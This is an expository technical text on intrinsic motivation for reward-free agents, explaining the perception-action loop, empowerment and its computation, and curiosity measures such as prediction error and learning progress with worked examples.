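# Intrinsic motivation in artificial agents when environment dynamics are unknown

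## Agents that act without a reward: the basic concepts

An agent here is any program or robot that receives sensor readings and issues actions. In artificial intelligence, intrinsic motivation is a measure that an agent computes from its interaction with the world, or from its model of the world, and uses to rank its possible actions without an external reward. Such measures, or drives, include empowerment (roughly, how much control the agent has over what it will later sense) and several forms of curiosity (how much it is learning, or how wrong its predictions were).

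Most learning agents work differently. In reinforcement learning, an agent adjusts its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, so as to collect as much reward as possible over time. In symbols, it maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. These methods are highly effective when the reward is dense, as Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, notes, but somebody has to write the reward. That is easy for chess and hard for a robot that starts up in an unfamiliar building with no particular task. An intrinsic measure can take the place of $r_t$ and leave the rest of the algorithm as it was, which is one of the uses that Oudeyer and Kaplan,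 in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, propose for it.

Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) ask in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, "Under minimal assumptions, how should an agent act?" The question is harder when an agent without a reward also does not know how its world works, and so cannot predict what its actions will do. Intrinsic motivation looks well suited to this case because, according to *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026), it allows exploration without outside information about the environment's states, transitions and rewards.

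The term comes from psychology. Baldassarre, Stafford and colleagues (2014), in *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended development in animals, humans, and robots*, trace it to a 1950 study in which Harry Harlow and colleagues tried to explain why rhesus monkeys would work at mechanical puzzles for long periods with no prize on offer. The dominant theory of the day, on which animals act to correct physiological imbalances such as hunger, could not account for this. Computing took the idea over in the early 1990s, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed algorithms that reward an agent for improving its own predictions, and Andrew Barto, Satinder Singh and others made the link to psychology explicit in 2004 and 2005. (Some computing papers, that of Biehl and colleagues among them, credit the term to Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, whose definition of 2000 is widely quoted. It is half a century older.)

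Intrinsic motivation differs from internal motivation, though roboticists have sometimes used "intrinsic" to mean "internal". Oudeyer and Kaplan call a measure intrinsic if it compares information from different stimuli without regard to what the stimuli mean. A search for surprising situations qualifies, but a search for food does not. A robot that returns to its charger because its own circuits register a low battery has an internal motive, but Oudeyer and Kaplan would not call it intrinsic, because the measure depends on one particular channel meaning "energy". Belikov instead calls a reward intrinsic if the agent can compute it solely from what it observes during its lifetime, without using hidden properties of the environment. The battery reward would probably meet this definition. Some of the best-known drives may not, because their definitions refer to the environment's true workings,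 which are hidden.

### The perception-action loop

To state that problem exactly, we need to describe how the agent and the world affect each other. The standard description is the perception-action loop, in which the world produces a sensor value, the sensor value changes the agent's memory, the memory determines an action, and the action changes the world. Researchers write the loop as a causal Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each cause to its direct effects and every variable has a table of probabilities given its causes. The version below is from Biehl and colleagues.

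A robot in a corridor of ten cells can roll forward, roll back, switch a lamp on, or switch it off. The lamp lights the whole corridor, and the robot's only sensor reads either bright or dark. The environment state $e$ consists of the robot's cell and whether the lamp is on.

At time 0, the state $e_0$ produces the first reading $s_0$, which sets the memory $m_1$. The memory determines the first action, $a_1$. The action and $e_0$ produce the new state $e_1$, which produces the reading $s_1$. $m_1$, $a_1$ and $s_1$ produce the memory $m_2$, and the cycle repeats until a final step $T$. Six probability distributions specify the loop.

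| Distribution | Name | Part of | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p(e_0)$ | initial environment distribution | environment | where the robot starts, and whether the lamp is on |
| $p(e_t \mid a_t, e_{t-1})$ | environment dynamics | environment | what each command does to position and lamp |
| $p(s_t \mid e_t)$ | sensor dynamics | environment | how often the sensor reads "bright" when the lamp is on |
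| $p(m_1 \mid s_0)$ | initial memory step | agent | how the robot stores its first reading |
| $p(m_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, m_{t-1})$ | memory dynamics | agent | how it adds later readings and actions |
| $p(a_t \mid m_t)$ | action generation | agent | which command it issues, given its memory |

Multiplied along the arrows, they give the probability of any complete history:

$$p(e_0)\,p(s_0 \mid e_0)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(m_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, m_{t-1})\,p(a_t \mid m_t)\,p(e_t \mid a_t, e_{t-1})\,p(s_t \mid e_t)$$

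(At $t=1$ there is no earlier action or memory, and the memory term is simply $p(m_1 \mid s_0)$.)

The robot's wheels count as part of the environment rather than the agent, because an action is only the signal sent to the motors. If the wheels slip, so that "forward" moves the robot eight times in ten, the slip is part of the environment dynamics. Likewise, if a light sensor misreads one time in ten, its errors are part of the sensor dynamics. An agent that does not know these dynamics may therefore know as little about its own body as it does about the room.

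Versions of the loop differ in what the agent remembers. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, also describe a memoryless agent, whose action depends only on the current sensor value. Chen and Prokopenko (2024), in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, include a memory but draw no arrow from the action to it. Biehl and colleagues draw that arrow, because an agent that picks actions partly by chance cannot work out from its earlier memory which one it picked. The robot could hardly learn what the lamp switch does from a memory that omits when it pressed the switch.

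They then give the agent a perfect memory, which stores every past reading and action. This would take a lot of storage with camera images, and it is less realistic than a memory that keeps only useful summaries. But it fixes the memory dynamics, so if the environment is also fixed, only the agent's policy, $p(a_t \mid m_t)$, is left to design.

### The true dynamics and the agent's model

Every $p$ in the table describes the physical world, including the agent. Biehl and colleagues use $q$ for the probabilities in the agent's internal model, and the same convention applies below. In the corridor, the true probability that "forward" moves the robot is $p = 0.8$. A robot that has never tried the command might start from $q = 0.5$. Experience should bring $q$ closer to $p$, but it may not if the model is too crude or the robot rarely tries the command.

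The model must have the same actions and sensor values as the real loop, since otherwise the agent could not enter its own records into it. The model's hidden states need not match the real ones. The robot could model its ten-cell corridor as three cells and still forecast light and dark, though the forecasts might be inaccurate.

Psychologists recognized this distinction before roboticists did. In a 1965 passage that Oudeyer and Kaplan quote, Daniel Berlyne wrote that the uncertainty behind exploration is subjective, meaning that it depends on the probabilities the individual assigns, whereas the standard measure in information theory depends on objective probabilities. In this report's notation, Berlyne's uncertainty is a function of $q$.

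The notation in work on active inference can be confusing. This theory, which has roots in neuroscience, treats perception and action as one process of inference. In writing on it, $p$ often stands for the agent's model and $q$ for an approximation that the agent computes from it. Chen and Prokopenko use the letters this way when they present the theory.

Ignorance of $p$ also varies in degree. The robot might know what its commands do but not which cell it is in, or it might not know what any command does. Biehl and colleagues note that analyses often give the agent part of the true dynamics to simplify the computation.

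### Four measures of information

Most drives in this field combine a few quantities from information theory, all measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2.

Entropy measures uncertainty about a variable before anyone observes it:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. If the robot is equally likely to be in any of its ten cells, its position has an entropy of about 3.32 bits. The conditional entropy $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known.

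Mutual information is the difference between the two, the number of bits that knowing one variable gives, on average, about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin to decide whether to switch the lamp on or off, and then reads its sensor. The mutual information between command and reading is 1 bit if the sensor is perfect, and about 0.53 bits if it misreads one time in ten. The measure is symmetric, so the reading gives as much information about the command as the command gives about the reading.

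Relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares two distributions over the same outcomes:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Chen and Prokopenko describe relative entropy as the information lost when one uses a model $q$ in place of the actual distribution $p$. For the slipping wheels, with $p = (0.8, 0.2)$ and $q = (0.5, 0.5)$, the loss is about 0.28 bits. It is zero only when the distributions agree. Unlike mutual information, relative entropy is not symmetric. Exchanging $p$ and $q$ in this example gives about 0.32 bits. It is infinite if the model assigns probability zero to something that can happen, which is a good reason for a learner not to rule things out early. Mutual information is a special case, the relative entropy between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent.

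Channel capacity is the largest mutual information between an input and an output that any choice of input distribution achieves:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

In the lamp example, the input is the command and the output is the reading of the error-prone sensor. A robot that always switches the lamp on gets 0 bits of mutual information, because the command never varies. If it switches the lamp on nine times in ten, it gets about 0.21 bits. If it chooses by flipping a fair coin, it gets 0.53 bits, and no other way of choosing does better, so 0.53 bits is the capacity. The capacity depends on the switch, the lamp and the sensor, not on how the robot usually acts. Without noise the calculation is simpler, and four actions with four distinguishable results give a capacity of $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits.

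All these formulas take probabilities as input, so they give different results for $p$ and $q$. Suppose the switch is wrongly modelled as dead, with readings that do not depend on the robot's command. The capacity computed from $q$ is then 0 bits, although the real channel's capacity is still 0.53 bits. Salge and colleagues note that when an agent calculates its empowerment, which is a channel capacity, from its world model, the result is an approximation that a poor model will skew. They also hope that, ideally, the information an agent can acquire for itself will be enough to compute empowerment. Whether it is enough depends on how the agent derives a usable $q$ from its record of readings and actions.

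### Learning, scoring, selecting

According to Biehl and colleagues, most approaches to perception and action consist of three steps. The agent updates its knowledge about the consequences of its actions, scores those consequences with an internal objective function that defines its drive, and then selects an action based on the scores. In the loop, the single distribution $p(a_t \mid m_t)$ covers all three steps, from the agent's memory $m_t$ to its action $a_t$.

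This division of the work is optional. Active inference, in its original form, combines learning and selection in one optimisation and ties both to a particular score. Biehl and colleagues separate these parts and find that the drive can be replaced while much of the rest is kept. The division is useful well beyond active inference. Two agents may learn about the corridor and choose actions in the same way, yet behave quite differently because one scores control and the other scores information. Two agents with the same drive may also behave differently because one has the better model.

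Unknown dynamics directly affect only the first step, but they also affect scoring and selection indirectly. An agent with access to $p$ might still be unsure which cell it occupies, but it would have nothing to learn about what its commands do. The agent computes scores from the consequences that $q$ predicts, so errors in the model cause errors in the scores. Some drives also reward the agent for learning the dynamics, and these have nothing left to reward once the dynamics are known. Selection determines which data the agent will learn from next. For example, the robot that models the switch as dead predicts no gain in control from the lamp. If it always takes the action with the highest score, it may never press the switch, and so never get the readings that would correct the model.

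## Empowerment when the dynamics are known

Suppose for now that the agent knows $p$, the true probabilities of its world. Empowerment then gives each state of the world a value in bits, according to how much the agent could influence what it will later sense. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005. They defined it as the capacity of the channel whose input is the agent's next $n$ actions and whose output is the resulting sensor value, given the present state:

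$$\mathcal{E}_n(e_t) = \max_{p(a_{t+1},\dots,a_{t+n})} I(A_{t+1},\dots,A_{t+n};\, S_{t+n} \mid e_t)$$

Salge and colleagues explain the appeal of empowerment with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one, even when they have no bottle to open, because it is good to be prepared. Empowerment quantifies this preparedness without requiring a list of tasks to prepare for.

The mutual information in the formula equals $H(S_{t+n} \mid e_t)$, the uncertainty about the outcome, minus $H(S_{t+n} \mid A_{t+1},\dots,A_{t+n}, e_t)$, the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. Varied outcomes therefore increase empowerment only if the agent's actions cause the variation. A robot facing a television that shows random static sees constantly changing images, but the static adds nothing to its empowerment unless the robot can control the pixels, as Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues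 (2024) point out in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*.

The maximisation runs over every way of choosing the actions, so empowerment measures potential control. A robot that sits still in the middle of a room has the same empowerment there as one that moves around. Belikov points out that empowerment depends on the state, the dynamics and the available actions, not on the policy. Training can change which states the agent visits and how much of the capacity it uses there, but not the capacity itself.

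### Reachable cells and noisy outcomes

In a deterministic environment, each action sequence has exactly one outcome, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor values the agent can produce.

A robot on a large open grid can move north, south, east or west, or stay, and can sense which cell it is in. Two steps allow 25 action sequences, but many of them end in the same place. From the centre, the robot can reach 13 cells: its own, the four neighbours and the eight cells two steps away. Its two-step empowerment there is $\log_2 13$, or about 3.70 bits. In a corner, the walls leave only 6 reachable cells, which gives about 2.58 bits.

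If a robot at the centre chose evenly among the 25 sequences, it would end up where it started one time in five, and the mutual information would be only about 3.54 bits. To reach the capacity, it would have to choose sequences so that it ended up in each of the 13 cells equally often.

Klyubin and colleagues first applied the measure to a maze of 100 cells with the same five actions. Five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits in the most confined cells, from which the agent could reach 11 cells, to 5.52 bits in the most open, from which it could reach 46.

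Noise lowers the value. In the lamp example, where the sensor misreads one time in ten, tossing a fair coin makes the two readings equally likely, and their entropy is 1 bit. Someone who knew the command would still be uncertain about the reading, by

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

The difference, about 0.53 bits, is the lamp's capacity. So an agent with two options may have only about half the one bit that two reliable options would give.

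Empowerment also depends on what the agent can sense. In another early experiment that Salge and colleagues describe, a box stood in the middle of an open grid. When the robot could push the box and sense where it was, empowerment was higher near the box, because different routes to the same cell could leave the box in different places. When the robot could push the box but not sense it, every cell had the same empowerment, as if there were no box. A fixed box lowered empowerment nearby by blocking the robot's way, whether or not the robot could sense it.

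### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

When the dynamics are noisy, counting outcomes no longer works, and computing empowerment requires searching for the best distribution over action sequences. The standard method is an algorithm that Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto each published in 1972. For a given state $e$, it runs as follows.

1. List the action sequences $a_1, \dots, a_K$ and give each a starting probability, for example $p_i = 1/K$. None may start at zero, because the algorithm cannot raise a zero.
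2. For each sequence, calculate how far its outcomes differ from those of the whole mixture:

$$d_i = \sum_s p(s \mid e, a_i)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s \mid e, a_i)}{\sum_j p_j\, p(s \mid e, a_j)}$$

3. Estimate the empowerment as $\sum_i p_i d_i$. Stop if the estimate has hardly changed since the last round.
4. Multiply each $p_i$ by $2^{d_i}$, rescale the results so that they sum to 1, and return to step 2.

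Only step 2 uses the transition probabilities, in the term $p(s \mid e, a)$, which appears there three times. This term combines the environment dynamics over all $n$ steps with the sensor dynamics at the end. An agent that has only a model of these dynamics must use $q$ instead of $p$.

Consider a robot on a slippery floor. "Stay" always works, but "forward" moves it only half the time. The algorithm starts with probability 0.5 for each command. "Stay" gets $d = 0.415$ and "forward" gets $d = 0.208$, so the first estimate is 0.311 bits. "Stay" scores higher because its outcome is certain, and step 4 therefore lowers the probability of "forward" to 0.464. The second estimate is 0.317 bits. The process settles at a probability of 0.4 for "forward" and a capacity of 0.322 bits, where both commands have the same $d$. (In the lamp example, the even starting distribution is already the best one,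 and the estimate never changes.)

The calculation soon requires a lot of computation. With five actions, there are 25 possible sequences over two steps, 3,125 over five and nearly 9.8 million over ten, and the agent needs outcome probabilities for all of them in every state it evaluates. To reduce this work, Tom Anthony and colleagues proposed in 2011 keeping only the few sequences that contribute most to empowerment and building longer ones from their end points.

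### Acting on the measure

Empowerment gives values to states, so the agent still needs a rule for choosing actions. The usual rule is greedy. The agent takes the action that leads, on average, to the next state with the highest empowerment:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{e'} p(e' \mid a, e)\,\mathcal{E}_n(e')$$

The agent also needs the dynamics to predict where each action will take it. On the open grid, a robot that starts in a corner, where empowerment is 2.58 bits, moves along the wall to a cell with 3.00 bits, then away from the wall to one with 3.46, and reaches the maximum of 3.70 two moves later. It then has no reason to move, because no neighbouring cell has higher empowerment.

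The action sequences used to calculate empowerment are hypothetical. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, call them probing actions, and the agent never carries them out to calculate a state's value. An empowered agent may therefore do very little. Salge and colleagues say the measure is not designed for exploration, because an agent in a state of high empowerment has no motive to find out more about the rest of the world. They treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death, and an agent that maximises empowerment will avoid getting stuck in such a state, where nothing it does has an effect it can perceive.

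The horizon $n$ has to suit the environment. With a one-step horizon, empowerment distinguishes a robot in a cell-sized gap between walls from one in the open, but it doesn't distinguish a robot in a small room from one in the open. If the horizon is too long, the robot in the 100-cell maze can reach every cell from any other, so every cell has an empowerment of $\log_2 100$, about 6.64 bits. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent that can do everything from everywhere gets no guidance from empowerment. Empowerment is also the same everywhere if the agent's sensors record every action it has taken, since every action sequence then has a distinct outcome.

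### Continuous systems and the pendulum

Robots have joint angles and speeds, which vary continuously, and no general formula for the capacity of a continuous channel exists. In their 2024 paper, Tiomkin and colleagues make the problem tractable by assuming that actions and noise are both small. They write the dynamics as

$$dx = f(x)\,dt + g(x)\,da + d\eta$$

where $f$ is what the system does by itself, $g$ is how actions feed into it, and $\eta$ is noise. They then take the path that the system would follow if left alone and ask how a small action early on would shift the state later. To a first approximation the shift is proportional to the action, and a matrix $F$ collects the proportions. Each entry of $F$ is the sensitivity of one later state to one earlier action, and comes from multiplying the derivatives of the dynamics along the path.

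With Gaussian noise, this is a channel whose capacity engineers have long known how to compute:

$$\mathcal{C}(x) = \max_{\sigma_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i \sigma_i = P}\ \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \ln\bigl(1 + \rho_i(x)\,\sigma_i\bigr)$$

The $\rho_i$ are the singular values of $F$, which give the strength of the response in each independent direction. $P$ is the total power available for actions, and $\sigma_i$ is the share that goes to direction $i$. The natural logarithm gives the answer in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. The best allocation puts power into the most responsive direction first, and begins to use the next one when extra power in the first gains no more than it would in the next.

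Empowerment is high where small actions have large later effects. Tiomkin and colleagues connect this to Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast nearby trajectories move apart. A limiting case of their formula gives the same exponents, restricted to the directions in which the agent can push.

A slight push to a pendulum near the upright position grows into a fall to the left or the right, but near the bottom gravity cancels the push. In the simulation the pendulum was 1 metre long, weighed 1 kilogram and started at the bottom. The motor could apply at most 1 newton-metre of torque, enough to hold the pendulum only about 6 degrees from hanging straight down. The controller looked half a second ahead and greedily increased empowerment. Although nobody had specified upright as the goal, it swung the pendulum back and forth until it reached the top after about 13 seconds, and then kept it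 there with very small torques. The same method balanced a double pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint, and a pole on a moving cart.

The controller had the equations of motion from the start, so the experiment shows which behaviour the drive favours once the dynamics are known. It does not test whether an agent could learn enough about the dynamics to find that behaviour. Tiomkin and colleagues argue that estimates of the dynamics around the current state should be sufficient. They also doubt that the greedy rule could control anything as complex as a humanoid robot.

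Empowerment does not always favour standing up either. In earlier simulations that Salge and colleagues discuss, the result depended on the motor's power limit. A weak motor makes the top attractive, but a stronger one can force the pendulum from the bottom into other positions, so the bottom also becomes highly empowered and the pendulum may stay there. Salge and colleagues explain that greedy control does so well in this case because a moving pendulum cannot hold its position, so it gets carried through regions of low empowerment that would have stopped a robot in a maze.

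### What the agent knows, and whether it can react

The definition assumes that the agent knows its present state. If it doesn't, its empowerment may be lower. Suppose the lamp switch in the corridor works normally in the left half and in reverse in the right half. A robot that has a perfect sensor and knows which half it is in has 1 bit of empowerment. If it has no information about which half it is in, both commands are equally likely to produce light, and its empowerment is 0. Partial knowledge of the state, which Salge and colleagues call a context, gives a value from 0 to 1 bit.

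The 2005 definition also assumes that the agent acts open-loop, without feedback. It fixes all $n$ actions in advance and looks only at the final outcome. Suppose the corridor robot, whose "forward" command works eight times in ten, can sense its cell and wants to end up exactly one cell ahead after two steps. The best fixed sequence is "forward, stay", which succeeds with probability 0.8. A robot that can react will try "forward" again if the first attempt fails, which raises the probability to 0.96. Open-loop empowerment leaves out this extra control, an omission that matters most where noise can push the agent into something irreversible, such as a fall.

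In 2013, Salge and colleagues expected that closing the loop, or letting an agent adjust its actions to what happens along the way, would make little difference in most scenarios. In 2025, Tiomkin and colleagues, including Salge and Polani from the 2013 group, defined process empowerment for the scenarios where it does. It considers policies that can make these adjustments instead of fixed action sequences. When the agent's actions completely determine its path, process empowerment equals the open-loop value. In three noisy test environments, including a windy bridge and a race against an occasionally obstructive opponent, it was the more robust drive. All three environments were discrete, and the designers chose them to bring out the difference.

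A third distinction is between the control an agent could have and the control it exercises. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, call these potential and effective empowerment, and illustrate them with a hiker. A hiker who maximises potential empowerment climbs to the peak, from which many trails lead down, and stays there. One who maximises effective empowerment walks down the trails, taking a different one each time.

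Their formal version uses skills, which are policies each indexed by a code $z$. The agent draws a code, follows the matching policy, and reaches a future state $S_+$. Effective empowerment is the mutual information $I(Z; S_+)$ a particular set of skills achieves from a given starting state. Potential empowerment is the largest value any set of skills could achieve from that state. Belikov's "on-policy empowerment" is the single-action counterpart of effective empowerment, and it too cannot exceed the capacity.

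Ji and colleagues observe that the popular algorithms that learn skills by maximising mutual information optimise only effective empowerment. An agent trained this way learns to use the options it has where it starts, but does not look for a place that has more of them. Many of these algorithms also draw the code uniformly from a finite list, so the mutual information can fall short of the capacity for the same reason that it did with equal odds on the slippery floor. Ji and colleagues prove that drawing uniformly from a continuous range of codes avoids this loss.

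### Central states and bottlenecks

In the original maze, cells with high empowerment tended to have a short average distance to all other cells. This was surprising because empowerment is calculated over only a few steps, while average distance depends on the whole maze. Anthony and colleagues found a similar correlation in 2008, both in grids with a pushable box and in random networks. The correlation did not hold when the box was beyond the agent's horizon. The exact connection between empowerment and average distance remained unexplained for years.

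Ji and colleagues prove one version of it. They assume that the agent observes the full state and that its skills can react to events. They also read off the future state at a random time. At each step the run ends with probability $1-\gamma$, so a $\gamma$ of 0.5 gives a horizon of about 2 steps and a $\gamma$ of 0.95 about 20. Each policy then produces a probability distribution over future states. If $\mathcal{P}(s_0)$ is the set of all the distributions that the agent can produce from state $s_0$, then

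$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0) = \min_{q}\ \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s_0)} D(p\,\|\,q)$$

Here $q$ is any distribution over future states, rather than the agent's model. The formula gives the $q$ that minimises the divergence for the policy it fits worst. That $q$ is the centre of the set of distributions the agent's policies can produce, and the remaining divergence is the set's radius, which equals potential empowerment. The best skills all lie at the edge of the set, at equal distance from the centre, just as the two commands on the slippery floor ended with the same $d$.

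The centre in this theorem is a distribution over futures, not a place. A highly empowered state is "central" in that the agent's policies lead from it to very different futures. In an open grid of 25 cells, the most empowered state is the middle cell. In another grid, the agent needed a key to reach some areas, and it fetched the key before going to the middle. Being in the middle cell was the most empowered state only when the agent had the key.

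Suppose the agent starts from $s_0$ repeatedly until an attempt ends in a particular future state. Committing to one skill, instead of drawing a new one for each attempt, can lower the logarithm of the number of attempts needed. Potential empowerment also equals the largest average reduction the agent can get this way. If random skills reach a state once in ten attempts and the right skill reaches it once in two, that state contributes $\log_2 5$, about 2.32 bits.

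Ji and colleagues infer from this that bottlenecks such as doorways have high empowerment, since an agent in a doorway must commit to one side. Bottlenecks do not appear in the formula, and the evidence for this claim comes from small grids. In a room of 64 cells with a dividing wall, empowerment over a short horizon was high both at the door and in the middle of each half, while a long horizon concentrated the high values at the door.

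Salge and colleagues hypothesised that an empowered agent is better placed for tasks it will be given later, and Ji and colleagues confirm a limited form of this. Suppose there are finitely many states, and each is assigned an independent random reward with mean zero, so that no state is favoured in advance. An agent that then picks its best skill will earn, on average, at least about half of its mutual information in nats.

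That is a guaranteed minimum, so the more empowered of two states is not necessarily the better starting point. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can reliably reach either of two targets, which gives 1 bit. In another, an agent can aim at any of three targets but hits the right one only 77% of the time, which gives about 0.57 bits. Under the paper's assumptions, the second agent does better on average, with an expected best reward of about 0.95 against 0.80. Part of this difference comes from the assumption that rewards vary more when there are more targets. With equal variability, the first agent would do slightly better, but the second would overtake it if its accuracy rose to 80%. The guarantee also disappears if rewards depend mainly on things that the agent's skills do not affect, because empowerment can then be arbitrarily large while the skills are no help.

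### Unlimited bits from tiny movements

The most serious objection to empowerment in continuous systems is that trivial behaviour can produce enormous values. Because a real number has infinitely many digits, an agent that could set and read a joint angle exactly could send itself unlimited information by moving that joint very slightly. Ji and colleagues show that this information might be worth very little. They construct environments in which any number of perfectly distinguishable skills all end within a tiny distance $\epsilon$ of the same point. The mutual information grows without limit as skills are added, but for any reward that changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, no two skills differ in expected reward by more than $2\epsilon$.

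The usual reply, which is correct for physical robots, is that noise in the sensors and motors makes the capacity finite as long as the agent's power is also limited. (With unlimited power, the agent could space its outcomes far enough apart to overcome any noise.) But finite values can still be silly. Suppose a robot can move a finger over a range of about a millimetre and sense its position to within a nanometre. By the Gaussian formula, that channel carries about 20 bits. If the robot can also drive over a range of about a metre in each of two directions and sense its location to within a centimetre, each direction carries about 6.6 bits, for a total of about 13.3. By this measure, being able to move the finger is worth about 1.5 times as much as being able to move around the room.

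So the designer also has to choose a resolution, which is how far apart two outcomes must be to count as different. In the pendulum simulation, Tiomkin and colleagues set it by adding noise to the observation of the final state. A simulation has no natural noise level, and if the resolution is very fine, every action may have a distinguishable outcome in every state, which makes all states equally empowered. Cruder methods, such as rounding, can create false differences in empowerment between states. Salge and colleagues describe an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2 and has its position rounded to the nearest whole number. It appears to have more control at 1.5 than at 1.0, although the line is the same everywhere, because a step from 1.5 can change the rounded value.

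The choice of variables matters at least as much. If the robot computes empowerment from its location sensor alone, the finger no longer contributes, and the robot has a reason to move to open space. Salge and colleagues recommend choosing sensors this way to direct an agent's behaviour. This works, but it also builds some of the designer's goals into the measure, even though no one has written a reward.

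## Drives based on prediction and learning

Researchers who want an agent to explore usually turn to curiosity, since empowerment is not a drive to explore, but they use the word "curiosity" for several different measures. Schmidhuber's *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) defines it as the desire to improve a predictor of the environment's reactions. In Still and Precup's *An information-theoretic approach to curiosity-driven reinforcement learning*, the agent chooses the policy whose latest state and action carry the most information about the future. Schmidhuber's agent stops seeking out whatever it can already predict, while Still and Precup's may continue to seek it out because their measure rewards predictability.

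Four measures account for most of the confusion: predictive information, prediction error, learning progress and information gain.

### Predictive information

Predictive information is the mutual information between past and future sensor values:

$$I(S_{\text{past}};S_{\text{future}}) = H(S_{\text{future}}) - H(S_{\text{future}} \mid S_{\text{past}})$$

Predictive information is the entropy of a data stream's future minus the entropy that remains once its past is known. Chen and Prokopenko describe these two terms as the diversity of the future and its unpredictability. The difference is zero for a stream that never changes and also for one that is purely random. Bialek and Tishby, in *Predictive Information*, proposed it as a measure of the complexity of any data stream, with no agent in mind. Biehl and colleagues credit its use as a drive to Nihat Ay and colleagues, in 2008.

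Suppose the corridor robot has a perfect light sensor, and we compare each reading with the next. If the robot leaves the lamp on, the readings never vary and the predictive information is 0 bits. If it sets the lamp by tossing a fair coin at every step, the readings vary as much as they can, but none helps predict the next, so the value is again 0 bits. If it switches the lamp at every step, bright and dark are equally common and each reading determines the next, which gives 1 bit. If it switches the lamp at random in one step out of ten, the value is about 0.53 bits. Longer cycles score higher, and a patrol through ten rooms that all look different gives $\log_2 10$, or about 3.32 bits.

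These values differ even though the corridor is the same, because predictive information, unlike empowerment, depends on the policy. *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors* (2013) uses this dependence to shape the behaviour of robots controlled by small neural networks. The networks' connection strengths adjust during operation to increase a modified form of predictive information. The robots systematically explored their range of possible behaviour.

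This drive probably should not count as curiosity. Magrans de Abril and Kanai (2018), in *A unified strategy for implementing curiosity and empowerment driven reinforcement learning*, classify drives by the direction in which information flows. They group rewards for predictable successive readings with empowerment, where information flows from the agent to the environment, and reserve "curiosity" for drives where it flows the other way. That grouping seems better, because a robot that toggles its lamp at every step gets the highest possible one-step score for a two-valued sensor but may learn nothing.

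### Prediction error

The other three drives need an agent that has a model and makes forecasts with it. After the action $a_t$, the model forecasts a sensor value $\hat{s}_t$, and the agent's reward is the size of its mistake:

$$r_t = \lVert s_t - \hat{s}_t \rVert^2$$

If the model gives probabilities instead of a single forecast, the usual measure is surprise, $-\log_2 q(s_t \mid a_t, m_t)$, where $m_t$ is the agent's memory of earlier readings and actions. An event has a surprise of 0 bits if the model gave it a probability of 1, and 3 bits if the model gave it a probability of 1/8.

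Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, dates his first use of prediction error as a reward to 1990. The agent goes where its model predicts badly. As the model learns from what it observes there, its errors and the reward shrink. The controller then gets "bored", in Schmidhuber's word, and moves on to something it cannot yet predict. This works well in a deterministic world that the model can learn, because every error reflects something the agent could still find out.

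Rewarding an agent for its model's prediction errors can fail badly in a world with randomness, a fault Schmidhuber had identified by 1991. The model keeps making errors in the inherently unpredictable parts of the environment, so the agent keeps collecting reward there and has no reason to leave, even though the model cannot improve any further. This is now widely known as the noisy-television problem. The size of an error also doesn't indicate how hard it will be to correct. Schmidhuber wanted a system that would learn the easy things first, which would require some estimate of what further learning would achieve.

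### Learning progress

Schmidhuber's solution was to reward the fall in the error instead of the error itself:

$$r_t = \epsilon_{\text{before}} - \epsilon_{\text{after}}$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{before}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{after}}$ are the model's errors before and after it learns from the latest observation. Schmidhuber specifies in the 2010 paper that both versions of the model must be evaluated on the same data. Otherwise an agent could seem to make progress just by walking from a confusing room into a plain one.

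The 1991 system estimates the fall in error with a second learner, a "confidence module" that predicts the size of the world model's error in each situation.

1. The agent picks an action, usually the one it currently rates highest and sometimes a random one, and the world model forecasts the result.
2. The agent acts and observes what happens. The world model learns from the observation, and the confidence module learns from the size of the error.
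3. The reward is the error that the confidence module predicted for this situation before the update, minus the error it predicts now.
4. Q-learning, a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each action's long-term reward, updates its estimate for the action just taken.

Because Q-learning takes later rewards into account, the agent can learn to cross familiar ground to reach a place where it expects to make progress.

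Schmidhuber tested an agent rewarded for learning progress in an artificial world with 100 states, where some reactions were random and others deterministic. The model's error on the deterministic reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random search. The comparison did not include an agent rewarded for prediction error, so it shows that rewarding learning progress outperformed random search, but not that it prevents the attraction to randomness that prediction-error rewards can cause.

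In an example from the 2010 paper, an environment contains red boxes, each with a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and blue boxes, each with a generator of white noise. An agent rewarded for prediction error could watch the noise in one blue box indefinitely, whereas an agent rewarded for learning progress only has to learn the single rule of opening the next unopened red box.

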